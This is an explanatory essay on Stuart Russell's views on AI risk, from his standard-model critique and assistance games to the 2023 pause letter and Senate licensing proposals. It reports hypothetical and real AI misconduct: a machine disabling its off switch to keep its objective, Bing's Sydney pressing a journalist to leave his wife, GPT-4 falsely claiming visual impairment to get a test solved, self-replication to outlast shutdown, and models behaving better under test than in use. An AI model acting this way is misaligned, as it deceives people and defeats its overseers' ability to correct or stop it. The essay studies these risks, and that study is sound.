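# Stuart Russell's turn to urgency and binding AI regulation after ChatGPT

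## Russell's views on AI risk before GPT-4

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, he signed two public letters on the dangers of advanced AI and asked the US Senate for licensing and a regulatory agency. By then he had been warning for about ten years that people could lose control of AI. During that decade he thought the danger was grave but expected the most dangerous systems to be a long way off, and he aimed most of his demands at fellow researchers rather than governments.

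Russell's standing in the field gave his warnings weight. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) credits Russell with having educated generations of AI researchers through it. He also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping AI under human control. Russell set out his case for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The best-known earlier book on the subject was by a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that Russell's book was proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about.

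Russell came to the subject of AI risk gradually. In the last section of their 1995 textbook, "What If We Do Succeed?", he and Norvig reached no firm conclusion. By 2013, Russell recalls, he had decided that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried the idea out on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. The following April he made the argument in the *Huffington Post* with three physicists, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking.

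The systems that worried Russell did not exist yet. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He also calls it general-purpose AI, and he uses "superintelligent" for machines that go well beyond people. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems more capable than themselves. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

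### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell's argument starts from how AI researchers define success. Early on, they decided that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine finds the means. In chess, for example, a programmer defines checkmate and the program works out the moves. Control engineers, economists and statisticians work in much the same way. Russell calls this approach the "standard model", a phrase he told senators he had borrowed from physics (Russell, 2023).

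The objective has to be right. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too.

Russell illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. If a passenger tells the car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and it optimizes exactly that, it will drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must keep to the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to hold the maximum legal speed, and perhaps pushes other cars aside at the terminal to gain a few seconds. Each instruction leaves out something the passenger cares about, and the best solution to the incomplete problem often pushes the missing item to an extreme. With cars, engineers can find and correct many of these omissions using simulators and test drives. Russell worries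 about superintelligent systems that act on the whole world, because engineers could not simulate the world or try again after a failure.

Switching the machine off might not work. A sufficiently intelligent machine with the objective of fetching coffee would work out that it cannot do so once switched off, and would therefore plan to disable the switch. It would not need a programmed survival instinct or consciousness to do this. The same reasoning applies to nearly any fixed objective, so Russell blamed the standard model rather than careless programmers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, called a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" under that model.

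The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the scenario contradicted itself. He argued that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would hardly cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings, since intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals. Russell replied that a machine can weigh all the goals it has and still miss most of what people care about, and that nothing in the standard model makes it consider goals it wasn't given. This is a good answer if the machine maximizes a fixed objective, but advanced AI may not work that way.

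Russell's favorite evidence from existing technology, the effect of social media algorithms, was less secure. He argued that these algorithms, built to maximize clicks, had learned to make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable, and he partly blamed them for a resurgence of fascism. Slate Star Codex countered with studies in which YouTube's recommendations showed no natural tendency to radicalize viewers, but acknowledged that older versions of the algorithm may have been worse.

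### Why an uncertain machine would accept the off switch

Russell's alternative was to remove the fixed objective. He proposed three principles for designers: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior. The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and revises those probabilities as it watches what the person does.

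In a numerical example from Russell, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, with an average of +10. Dropping the plan has a value of 0. The robot can also explain the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

| The robot's choice | Expected value to the owner |
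|---|---|
| Book the hotel at once | +10 |
| Drop the plan | 0 |
| Explain the plan and let her decide | 40% × 0 + 60% × 30 = +18 |

The result in the last line depends on the owner knowing whether she would like the hotel. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike it, in which case she switches the robot off and loses nothing, and a 60% chance that she would like it, with an average value of 30 across those cases. The robot therefore serves her better by leaving the switch alone.

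The result is general. If U is the unknown value of the plan, acting immediately is worth the average of U, while deferring is worth the average of U with every negative case replaced by zero. The second average is never lower than the first or than zero, and it is higher than both whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. A robot that is certain, as every machine built on the standard model is, gains nothing by deferring.

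Russell acknowledged that the proof depends on certain conditions. It assumes a rational person, and deferring is worth less when the person makes mistakes. For example, an autonomous car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. The robot's uncertainty also shrinks as it learns, which is harmless only if it learns the truth. If it assumes that its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the real figure is 12, more evidence will make it increasingly confident of 25 cents. It will end up much like the old machines, sure of a wrong objective and with no reason to ask. To avoid this, the robot must rule nothing out in advance. Russell knew of no working system that could do this, though he wrote that the general idea fitted within current thinking about machine learning, which Slate Star Codex called "half-meaningless and half-reassuring". In a 2020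 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell said he did not know whether the approach was the final solution, only that it was a step in the right direction.

### "Say, eighty years"

Russell usually refused to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive, because earlier forecasters had embarrassed themselves, he saw no single threshold for machines to cross, and progress depended on conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

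Russell usually declined to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive, but he made an exception at a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos in 2015. The meeting's rules barred anyone from attributing remarks to participants, and he still prefaced his answer with "strictly off the record". He said that, barring catastrophes, it would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. By his account, less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* had published an article that named him, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline saying that "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race "within a generation".

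The headline made superintelligence sound much closer than Russell expected. His children were quite young, and he expected medical advances to give them long lives. In *Human Compatible* he put his timeline at "say, eighty years", which points to the 2090s, and called it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Surveys at the time suggested that most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. The two forecasts aren't quite comparable, because his was for superintelligence and theirs was for human-level AI. But he thought a fully general system would almost certainly already far exceed people in many areas, so that difference explains little of the gap between the timelines.

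Russell cautioned that superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly", and that people would probably be unprepared, if it were only one idea away, as the nuclear chain reaction had been. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the newspaper report the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Russell was "fairly confident" of some breathing space because he thought AI still needed several major breakthroughs, including real understanding of language, the ability to build new concepts on top of old ones, and planning over long periods.

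He held to that view until shortly before GPT-4. In 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that existing technology would not surpass human intelligence unless researchers solved these problems, although he expected them to "figure out language" in the coming decade. In the spring of 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Russell wrote that AGI was not close. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of text, processed thousands of times more text than any human has read, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought it too optimistic to suppose that more data and computing power would be enough. He expected the field to swing back from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability, but noted that many colleagues disagreed.

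### What he wanted done

Russell argued that work on AI risk should not wait, despite the long timeline. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he said, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take.

Russell thought the work needed was mainly scientific. He wanted researchers to "tear out and replace part of the foundations" of AI by removing the assumption of a known objective from search, planning, machine learning and the field's other branches. He thought commercial pressure would help, because a household robot that found the refrigerator empty and cooked the family cat for the children's dinner would put the whole domestic-robot industry out of business. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to want machines that ask before acting.

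Russell wrote in 2019 that he had no recommendation on control that a government could implement, and he thought general regulation would have to wait for research on safe designs. A law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no effect, he argued, because the terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method for meeting them. Once researchers had shown that safe designs worked, he imagined rules requiring software to conform to approved templates before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet. He expected Silicon Valley to fight such rules and hoped it would not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to overcome the resistance. His 2022 essay also put agreement among researchers before guidance for policymakers. He disliked the idea of banning AGI development because the benefits forgone would be enormous and he doubted that anyone could enforce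 a ban on ideas that people work out on whiteboards.

Russell was more willing to use the law when he could say exactly what it should forbid. He favored penalties for faking audio and video recordings of real people, and he campaigned for years for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human intervention. In January 2015 he sat on a webcast World Economic Forum panel in Davos, *A Brave New World?*. Space War reported that he predicted there that such weapons would cut a human combatant's average survival time to about ten seconds. Swissinfo identified him at another Davos debate as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

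Russell's central objection to autonomous weapons was scale. If no human has to supervise each killing, an attacker can kill a million times more people by buying a million times more hardware. By 2020 the treaty talks in Geneva had stalled, because they required consensus and the United States, Britain and Russia were among the countries opposed. Russell suggested that campaigners might have to go to the UN General Assembly instead. He treated these weapons as a separate issue from loss of control over AI, since they do not need to be very intelligent.

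### Did he think there was plenty of time?

The economist Robin Hanson opened his 2020 Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, by remarking that Russell "seems to say" there is still a lot of time and that he wants only a few people to look into the problem. As evidence he quoted the eighty-year passage and a joke Russell had taken from Alexander. In the joke, skeptics say that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and believers say the same thing with the clauses reversed. Dihal responded to the same line by saying that, for a skeptic like her, the emphasis should be on "a few".

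The book supports the part about time, with a qualification about sudden breakthroughs, but not the part about numbers. Russell quotes the joke to end an unproductive quarrel and get work started, and nine pages later he calls for AI to go in "a radically new direction". Hanson saw this too. He immediately went on to say that Russell's "ask is actually much larger", a huge and expensive change to AI and related disciplines, and his real complaint was that Russell had not justified it so far ahead of time.

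Hanson compared the book to a warning about nuclear weapons issued in the year 1500. Engineers have nearly always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. He argued that future AI might consist of many small services, none with global reach. He thought it was better to save resources and wait, since people would know a lot more a decade before the danger arrived.

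The two men differed most over whether anyone would get that decade of warning. Russell doubted it because of Szilard's walk. But he also believed that several breakthroughs were still missing, which would give people a fair chance of seeing some of them happen before the last one. In 2022 he still counted language understanding among the missing breakthroughs.

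## Spring 2023: GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. About a year earlier, Russell had called the understanding of such systems "brittle". Later that month Microsoft researchers published a paper on GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, then released an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Russell signed the letter and defended it in the *Guardian* on 2 April. On 30 May he signed a much shorter statement on the risk of human extinction, organized by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.

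Over these months Russell began pressing governments to act quickly. He said dangerous AI was closer than he had thought, though he never said how much closer. He still doubted that models like GPT-4 would become AGI just by getting bigger.

### What he signed

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and came out about a week later. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit the results. Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities,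 watermarks for AI-generated content and liability for harm. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

Russell told CNN that he wasn't involved in writing the pause letter. Explaining it to the World Economic Forum at a summit in San Francisco that spring, he said that the technology was moving fast and governments were moving slowly, so a pause would let regulation catch up. His emphasis differed from that of the letter, in which the six-month pause was mainly for agreeing on safety protocols. Six months is also very little time for a legislature to pass a law and set up an agency. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) reports that he argued in the *Guardian* that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

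In Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), a radio interview on 7 April, Russell's immediate complaint was that nobody understood how current AI systems worked, so nobody could guarantee how they would behave. He had not signed the letter out of fear that GPT-4 might take over the world, and said that current systems did not present that risk as far as anyone knew. He cited a Belgian man who had reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI tried to correct bad behavior by having people rate the model's answers, which Russell compared to saying "bad dog" and "good dog". The company had announced that GPT-4 was 29% better than its predecessor at avoiding forbidden answers, which he thought was still a very long way from perfect.

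The extinction statement was about future systems. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement gives no date and does not ask for a pause or a law, which probably made it easier for the heads of leading labs to sign. Russell's signature therefore shows how serious he thought the danger was, but not how soon he expected it.

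### How much closer?

The Microsoft researchers had spent weeks, or by Russell's later account months, testing what GPT-4 could and could not do. They reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. Russell told CNN it was "a pretty shocking development" that this team saw sparks of AGI. He was impressed because the team included two members of the US National Academies and had more experience with GPT-4 than almost anybody.

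Russell had been "mostly skeptical" that large language models (LLMs) were a route to real intelligence. He was relying on the team's judgment rather than his own tests, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. By July he was more cautious about the paper. In his Senate testimony he set it beside the opposite view of another distinguished team, who had called LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. He said there was considerable uncertainty about how intelligent the models were.

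Russell's clearest statement about his own timeline came at the end of the Science Friday interview. His estimate of when AI could present "a major control risk", he said, "has moved closer to the present than it was a few years ago". He gave no figure there or to CNN or the World Economic Forum, and the dates in his Senate testimony all came from other people, so these statements don't show how much GPT-4 shortened his timeline. His remark is also hard to compare with the eighty years he had suggested in 2019, because that figure was for superintelligence and this estimate was for any system powerful enough to threaten human control.

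In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell told senators that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously estimated. Hinton had once expected it to take 30 to 50 years or longer and now said 5 to 20. Hassabis would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. The researchers Russell had spoken to included people who were building the systems, though his conversations were not a survey.

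Russell then said that, in his own view, more data and computing power alone were unlikely to lead to AGI. He had said much the same before GPT-4.

### A piece of the puzzle

Russell thought LLMs were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but said nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or what other pieces were missing. He compared them to a page torn from a book, whose words sound intelligent because an intelligent person wrote them, though nobody thinks the paper itself is intelligent. He thought an LLM fell somewhere between the paper and a person, but could not say where. In April he had placed it "somewhere between an intelligent piece of paper and a parrot", or perhaps a little higher, according to Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter*. He warned that people find this hard to judge because they assume that anything that writes fluently must be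 intelligent.

His testimony listed several weaknesses in the LLMs of the time. They had no lasting memory, only the recent text in their context window. They passed input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so they could not deliberate at length first and had trouble making complex plans. They still got multi-digit addition wrong despite millions of examples and hundreds of complete explanations of the method in their training data, which raised doubts about how well they generalized. Russell's most ambitious example was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. People had built it on hundreds of years of advances in physics, and he said there was "not even the beginning of an idea" how LLMs could do something similar.

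He thought AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and named three:

- a design that is certain to give the system a consistent internal model of the world
- a way of learning in which discoveries build on earlier ones
- a way of planning and managing activity over long periods

The last two closely match items on his list from 2019. He had replaced another item on that list, understanding language, with a consistent model of the world. He had reason to doubt that ChatGPT had such a model, because it had told one of his colleagues that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and immediately afterwards that neither is bigger than the other. He had revised his list of obstacles because of GPT-4, but he was not persuaded that the remaining ones would be easy.

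Russell did not think these weaknesses were permanent. Programmers had already built Auto-GPT, which used GPT-4 to carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for a person, and Google hoped to combine LLMs with reinforcement learning in a project called Gemini. He also knew that people were trying to store plans in the text of a conversation, which would get around part of the memory problem. He doubted that bigger models alone would be enough, but he did not rule out an LLM combined with other components.

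### Why he wanted to hurry anyway

Russell supported his call for haste with the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Szilard's walk, which he had used in 2019. He now added that Rutherford had been asked whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years. Russell concluded that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", especially with enormous resources behind the effort. He cited the investor Ian Hogarth's figure that eight organizations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop AGI. That was about ten times the US National Science Foundation's budget for the same period.

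The story is evidence that experts misjudge what is possible, but weaker evidence that danger arrives suddenly. Szilard still needed a material that would sustain the reaction, and the first atomic bomb exploded twelve years after his walk. But that was much sooner than the 25 or 30 years Rutherford had dismissed as too soon, and Russell only needed to show that a confident "not soon" might be wrong.

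He added that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. People who prepare early waste some effort if AGI comes late, but if it comes before they are ready, they may lose control for good. Preparing early can therefore be the better choice even for someone who thinks early arrival unlikely. But the argument does not settle how much people should give up to prepare, and Russell was asking them to give up more than he had in 2019. He was mostly asking for research then, while a pause and new regulation would also delay useful products.

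Russell had two other reasons for haste, neither of which depended on a forecast. He told CNN that work on his alternative to the standard model had "moved ahead quite slowly", with perhaps fewer than 100 people working on it while tens of billions of dollars went into the usual approach. He also feared that industry would soon be too strong to regulate. He liked to cite the biologist Paul Berg, who helped organize a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on limits for genetic engineering. Berg concluded in 2008 that once commercial interests dominate the conversation, it is too late.

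### Would a model trained to imitate people acquire their goals?

Russell's older argument was about machines that pursue a fixed objective people give them. LLMs do not obviously fit that description, because their designers only train them to predict words. In 2023 he gave a separate reason to worry about LLMs.

People usually write with a goal, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, and that goal guides their choice of words. An LLM learns to imitate those choices, and having similar goals would help it do so. Russell therefore thought it reasonable to expect that training would produce many goal-seeking "modes", much as a multilingual model learns separate modes for different languages. Something in a conversation would switch on a mode, and the model would then choose words that served that mode's goal. The goals need not be consistent, so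 the same model might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

His main example was a February 2023 conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. Sydney told Roose at length that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but the chatbot kept returning to love. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

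Sydney's persistence looks like the pursuit of a goal, but Russell acknowledged that "you could come up with other explanations". A simple one is that after several declarations of love in a conversation, more of them are the most likely continuation. Russell also recalled that Roose had asked the chatbot to give free rein to its dark side, which would have encouraged a dramatic performance. In his other example, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a test designed to keep out machines, and claimed to be visually impaired so that the worker would help. GPT-4 was being deceptive, but it was doing so to complete a task people had set.

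The argument gives good reason to expect a model to behave within a conversation as if it had human goals. That is enough for manipulation, one of the dangers Russell drew from it. A loss of control would most plausibly require a model to have a goal of its own that lasts from one conversation to the next, and the argument does not establish this. By Russell's account, the conversation determines which mode is active, and the models of the time had no lasting memory and planned badly. The worry becomes more serious if developers fix those weaknesses, because a system that runs for weeks could pursue a goal for weeks. Russell saw no obvious remedy short of giving up on LLMs in their present form as a route to AGI, which he thought unlikely while billions of dollars a month were going into them.

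### The objections

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the pause letter cited. Its first note lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blamed present harms on the people and companies deploying automated systems and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful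 than GPT4", and the letter indeed gives no measure.

Russell told CNN that an LLM was "more than just a parrot", though it might not have any internal model of the world. The complaint about neglecting present harms applies less to him than to the letter. When CNN asked him about risks, he started with social media algorithms, discrimination in hiring and automated blackmail. In his Senate testimony, he also discussed bias, disinformation and lost jobs before turning to AGI.

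Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to each of the letter's fears in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They thought the real problem was careless use of AI rather than the flood of machine-made propaganda the signatories feared, and noted that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles it drafted with an automated tool. In response to the fear that all jobs would disappear, they pointed to companies using artists' work without payment and paying people less than $2 an hour to filter toxic content. They thought talk of losing control of civilization distracted from existing security holes that could expose users' private data. They also accused the signatories of helping the companies selling the models by exaggerating what the models could do.

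Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest objection was practical. The signatories had compared AI to human cloning and other technologies that society had stopped, but LLMs were far cheaper to build, and the knowledge needed to build them was already widespread. A compressed model in the same class as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to regulate particular uses through product safety and consumer protection law. Russell took the problem of uncontrolled copies seriously, but his answer was to redesign computers so that they would not run software without proof that it was safe. He called this a big change to the whole digital ecosystem, and it could not have been ready within a six-month pause.

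Narayanan also replied to the extinction statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reported. Ng argued that only governments could make a pause work, and that government intervention would damage competition and innovation. He expected AGI to take decades, so he thought a six-month pause would make little difference. LeCun thought that people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would very probably be smart enough to give them good objectives.

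LeCun also called Russell and his allies prophets of doom. Russell replied that they were "not predicting doom" and were only saying that someone needed to work on containment, as nuclear engineers do. This was consistent with his earlier warnings, which had always been about what would happen if AI developers did not change course. But his reply did not address LeCun's point about objectives. The imitation argument is a better response to that point, because if LLMs do pick up goals from human writing, nobody chooses those goals, however smart the designers are.

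Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that he had not signed the letter because it was "asking for too little". He wanted to shut development down. Russell, by contrast, told CNN that he wanted design rules to keep AI controllable as it became more powerful, and that the goal was not to stop it from becoming more intelligent than humans.

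Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, disagreed with him about how far the technology had come. In October 2023, Norvig and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas published an essay in *Noema*, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They acknowledged that the leading models had many flaws, but expected people to look back on them as the first real examples of AGI. Much of the disagreement was about what "AGI" meant. Norvig considered a system general if it could handle a very wide range of tasks, even if it did some of them badly. Russell's definition covered every relevant human ability, so a model that could not add long numbers did not meet it. In December, Russell (2023) told senators in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that some people thought AGI was already here in rudimentary form.

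### No lab paused

When the World Economic Forum interviewer suggested that nobody had paused, Russell said the question was "up for debate". He noted that China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information, which some people read as a ban on LLMs, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. This was a generous reading, since Russell did not know whether the letter had influenced China, and Altman had not promised to stop for six months. By July, Russell was telling senators about Google's work on Gemini.

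Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, wrote in September that companies had only sped up their adoption of AI since the letter. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and one of Russell's co-authors on the 2014 *Huffington Post* article, told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and he was delighted by the public debate that followed. He credited the letter with prompting Senate hearings, although ChatGPT's popularity would probably have brought some of that attention anyway.

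## The July 2023 Senate testimony and the objections to licensing

On 25 July 2023, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee how he thought Congress should regulate AI. In 2019 he had made no recommendation to governments on controlling AI, but now he proposed many measures, including licensing, a new agency and a power to take misbehaving systems off the market. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, wanted material for a law. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning from the University of Montreal, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

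Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Russell noted that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behavior by AI systems but had promised only to "give significant attention" to them. A company could keep that promise and still sell a system that behaved in those ways.

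When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no. He had told the World Economic Forum that spring that a voluntary code was no good where companies could make money by breaking it. He did not want to rely on lawsuits either. He said that governments set speed limits and fine drivers who break them rather than wait for a driver to kill somebody.

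### What Russell asked for

Russell considered licensing a precondition for other regulation. Providers of AI systems would need a government license and would register their hardware, software and possibly their large training runs. A regulator would then know what it was regulating and whom to fine. Russell did not say how powerful a system must be for the rules to apply. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress to license only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings thought that limit would make licensing especially inadequate.

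Russell argued that licensing need not be a heavy burden. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit to open, and the government requires training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open each year.

He also wanted the law to give researchers access to companies' systems and data. His own group had negotiated with a large social media platform for three years before the company pulled out. When he mentioned this to the director of the digital division at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, the director said about nine other people had told him the same story.

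Russell told the senators that people should have an "absolute right" to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Among other things, this would outlaw bots that pose as friends to sell products. He had yet to meet anyone who really objected to the idea, and he had called it a "gateway drug" that would get governments used to regulating the industry. He repeated his call for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and suggested starting with nuclear launches, since both the United States and China had said AI should not make that decision.

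The new agency would write rules itself, because Russell thought AI was changing too fast for Congress to keep up by passing bills. The European Union had already had to add a section on LLMs to its draft AI Act, because nobody had been thinking about them when the drafting began. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that a single "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. It recommended incident reporting and outside audits instead, both of which Russell also supported.

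His last two requests were for international coordination and research money. He wanted a global body, perhaps like the ones for nuclear energy, aviation or shipping, and he wanted countries to agree on its outlines before a summit Britain was planning for later that year. Foundations and private individuals were paying for most AI safety research, and he asked for much more public funding, possibly through an organization comparable to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The lines of research he listed included his own assistance games, though he admitted that the technology was far from ready to be a design the law could require.

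At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell chose the agency and the removal of systems that behave unacceptably. Licensing, which drew most of the criticism in the following months, was not one of his two priorities.

### A safety rule that nobody could write

Russell's proposals put the burden of proof on companies. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, he said, a company must show that its product meets safety criteria before selling it, without the government first having to show that the product is dangerous. He thought AI companies should carry the same burden, and if they could not meet it, "so be it".

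Licensing requires criteria, and Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write the most important one, a rule that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. Nobody knew how to identify the earlier systems that might develop into them, either. The law also could not require an approved safe design, as it does for nuclear plants, because none existed. Russell said the methods companies were using to make models behave were so unreliable that a nuclear plant relying on similar ones would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

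Russell's way around the gap was to ban particular kinds of conduct that a regulator could recognize. His list included:

- self-replication
- breaking into other computers
- helping people to make biological weapons
- defaming real people

A rule against self-replication is one example of how this would work. A system that has copied itself onto other machines may survive when its owner turns off the original, so the rule would guard against one route to loss of control without having to define the term. The provider would have to build in a way to shut down the system and every copy or active program derived from it, and show that it worked. If the provider detected self-replication, it would have to shut them all down and report the incident. The regulator would then take the system off the market and perhaps impose a fine. The system could return only after the company had demonstrated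 that it would never replicate itself again.

Russell expected the threat of withdrawal to do more good than the withdrawals themselves. No government agency could match what the industry was spending on AI, but a company that might lose its main product would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how that product worked.

Russell's scheme is weak against self-replication. He did not explain how anyone would detect a system copying itself, and the provider's off switch may not reach a copy on a stranger's computer. A regulator can act after a first case of defamation and limit the damage, but the first case of self-replication might already be a disaster. Russell acknowledged that his rules were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

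Russell tightened his proposed rules in December 2023, when the Senate held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the participants disagreed about how real the threat from AGI was. Russell's statement focused on the burden of proof. He now called the forbidden behaviors "red lines" and asked for proof, before release, that a system would not cross them. He also added leaking classified information to the list.

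Taken literally, his proposal would have kept every leading chatbot off the market. ChatGPT had already invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor, and Russell himself said nobody could guarantee how an LLM would behave. He accepted this consequence. He told the World Economic Forum that a nuclear operator could not excuse an exploding plant by saying that explosions were hard to prevent, and that a company whose system could not follow the rules should not release it. His proposal went much further than the six-month pause he had supported in March, since it had no end date and covered existing models.

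### Where the comparisons fail

Russell told senators that food safety experts had assured him there were far more regulations on sandwiches than on AI. The joke was a fair complaint about how little law there was. But a sandwich shop inspector knows what to check, such as the refrigerator's temperature, and the worst a bad sandwich can do is well understood.

Nuclear power was a closer match to the danger Russell had in mind, and he described how its safety standards had risen. Regulators used to require designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and they later raised the figure to a million years and then ten million. Engineers can make such calculations because they understand the materials and the design, but Russell said the understanding of AI was still in its infancy. The comparison shows his goal, though an AI regulator could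 not have asked for a similar number in 2023.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined a similar comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, in *An FDA for AI*. They found that approval works for drugs because the regulator can tell what the product is, measure its main risks, observe the tests and catch anyone who sells without permission. AI meets each of these conditions poorly. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it and change its risks. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, but testers of AI tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. An advanced model might also behave better in a test than in use.

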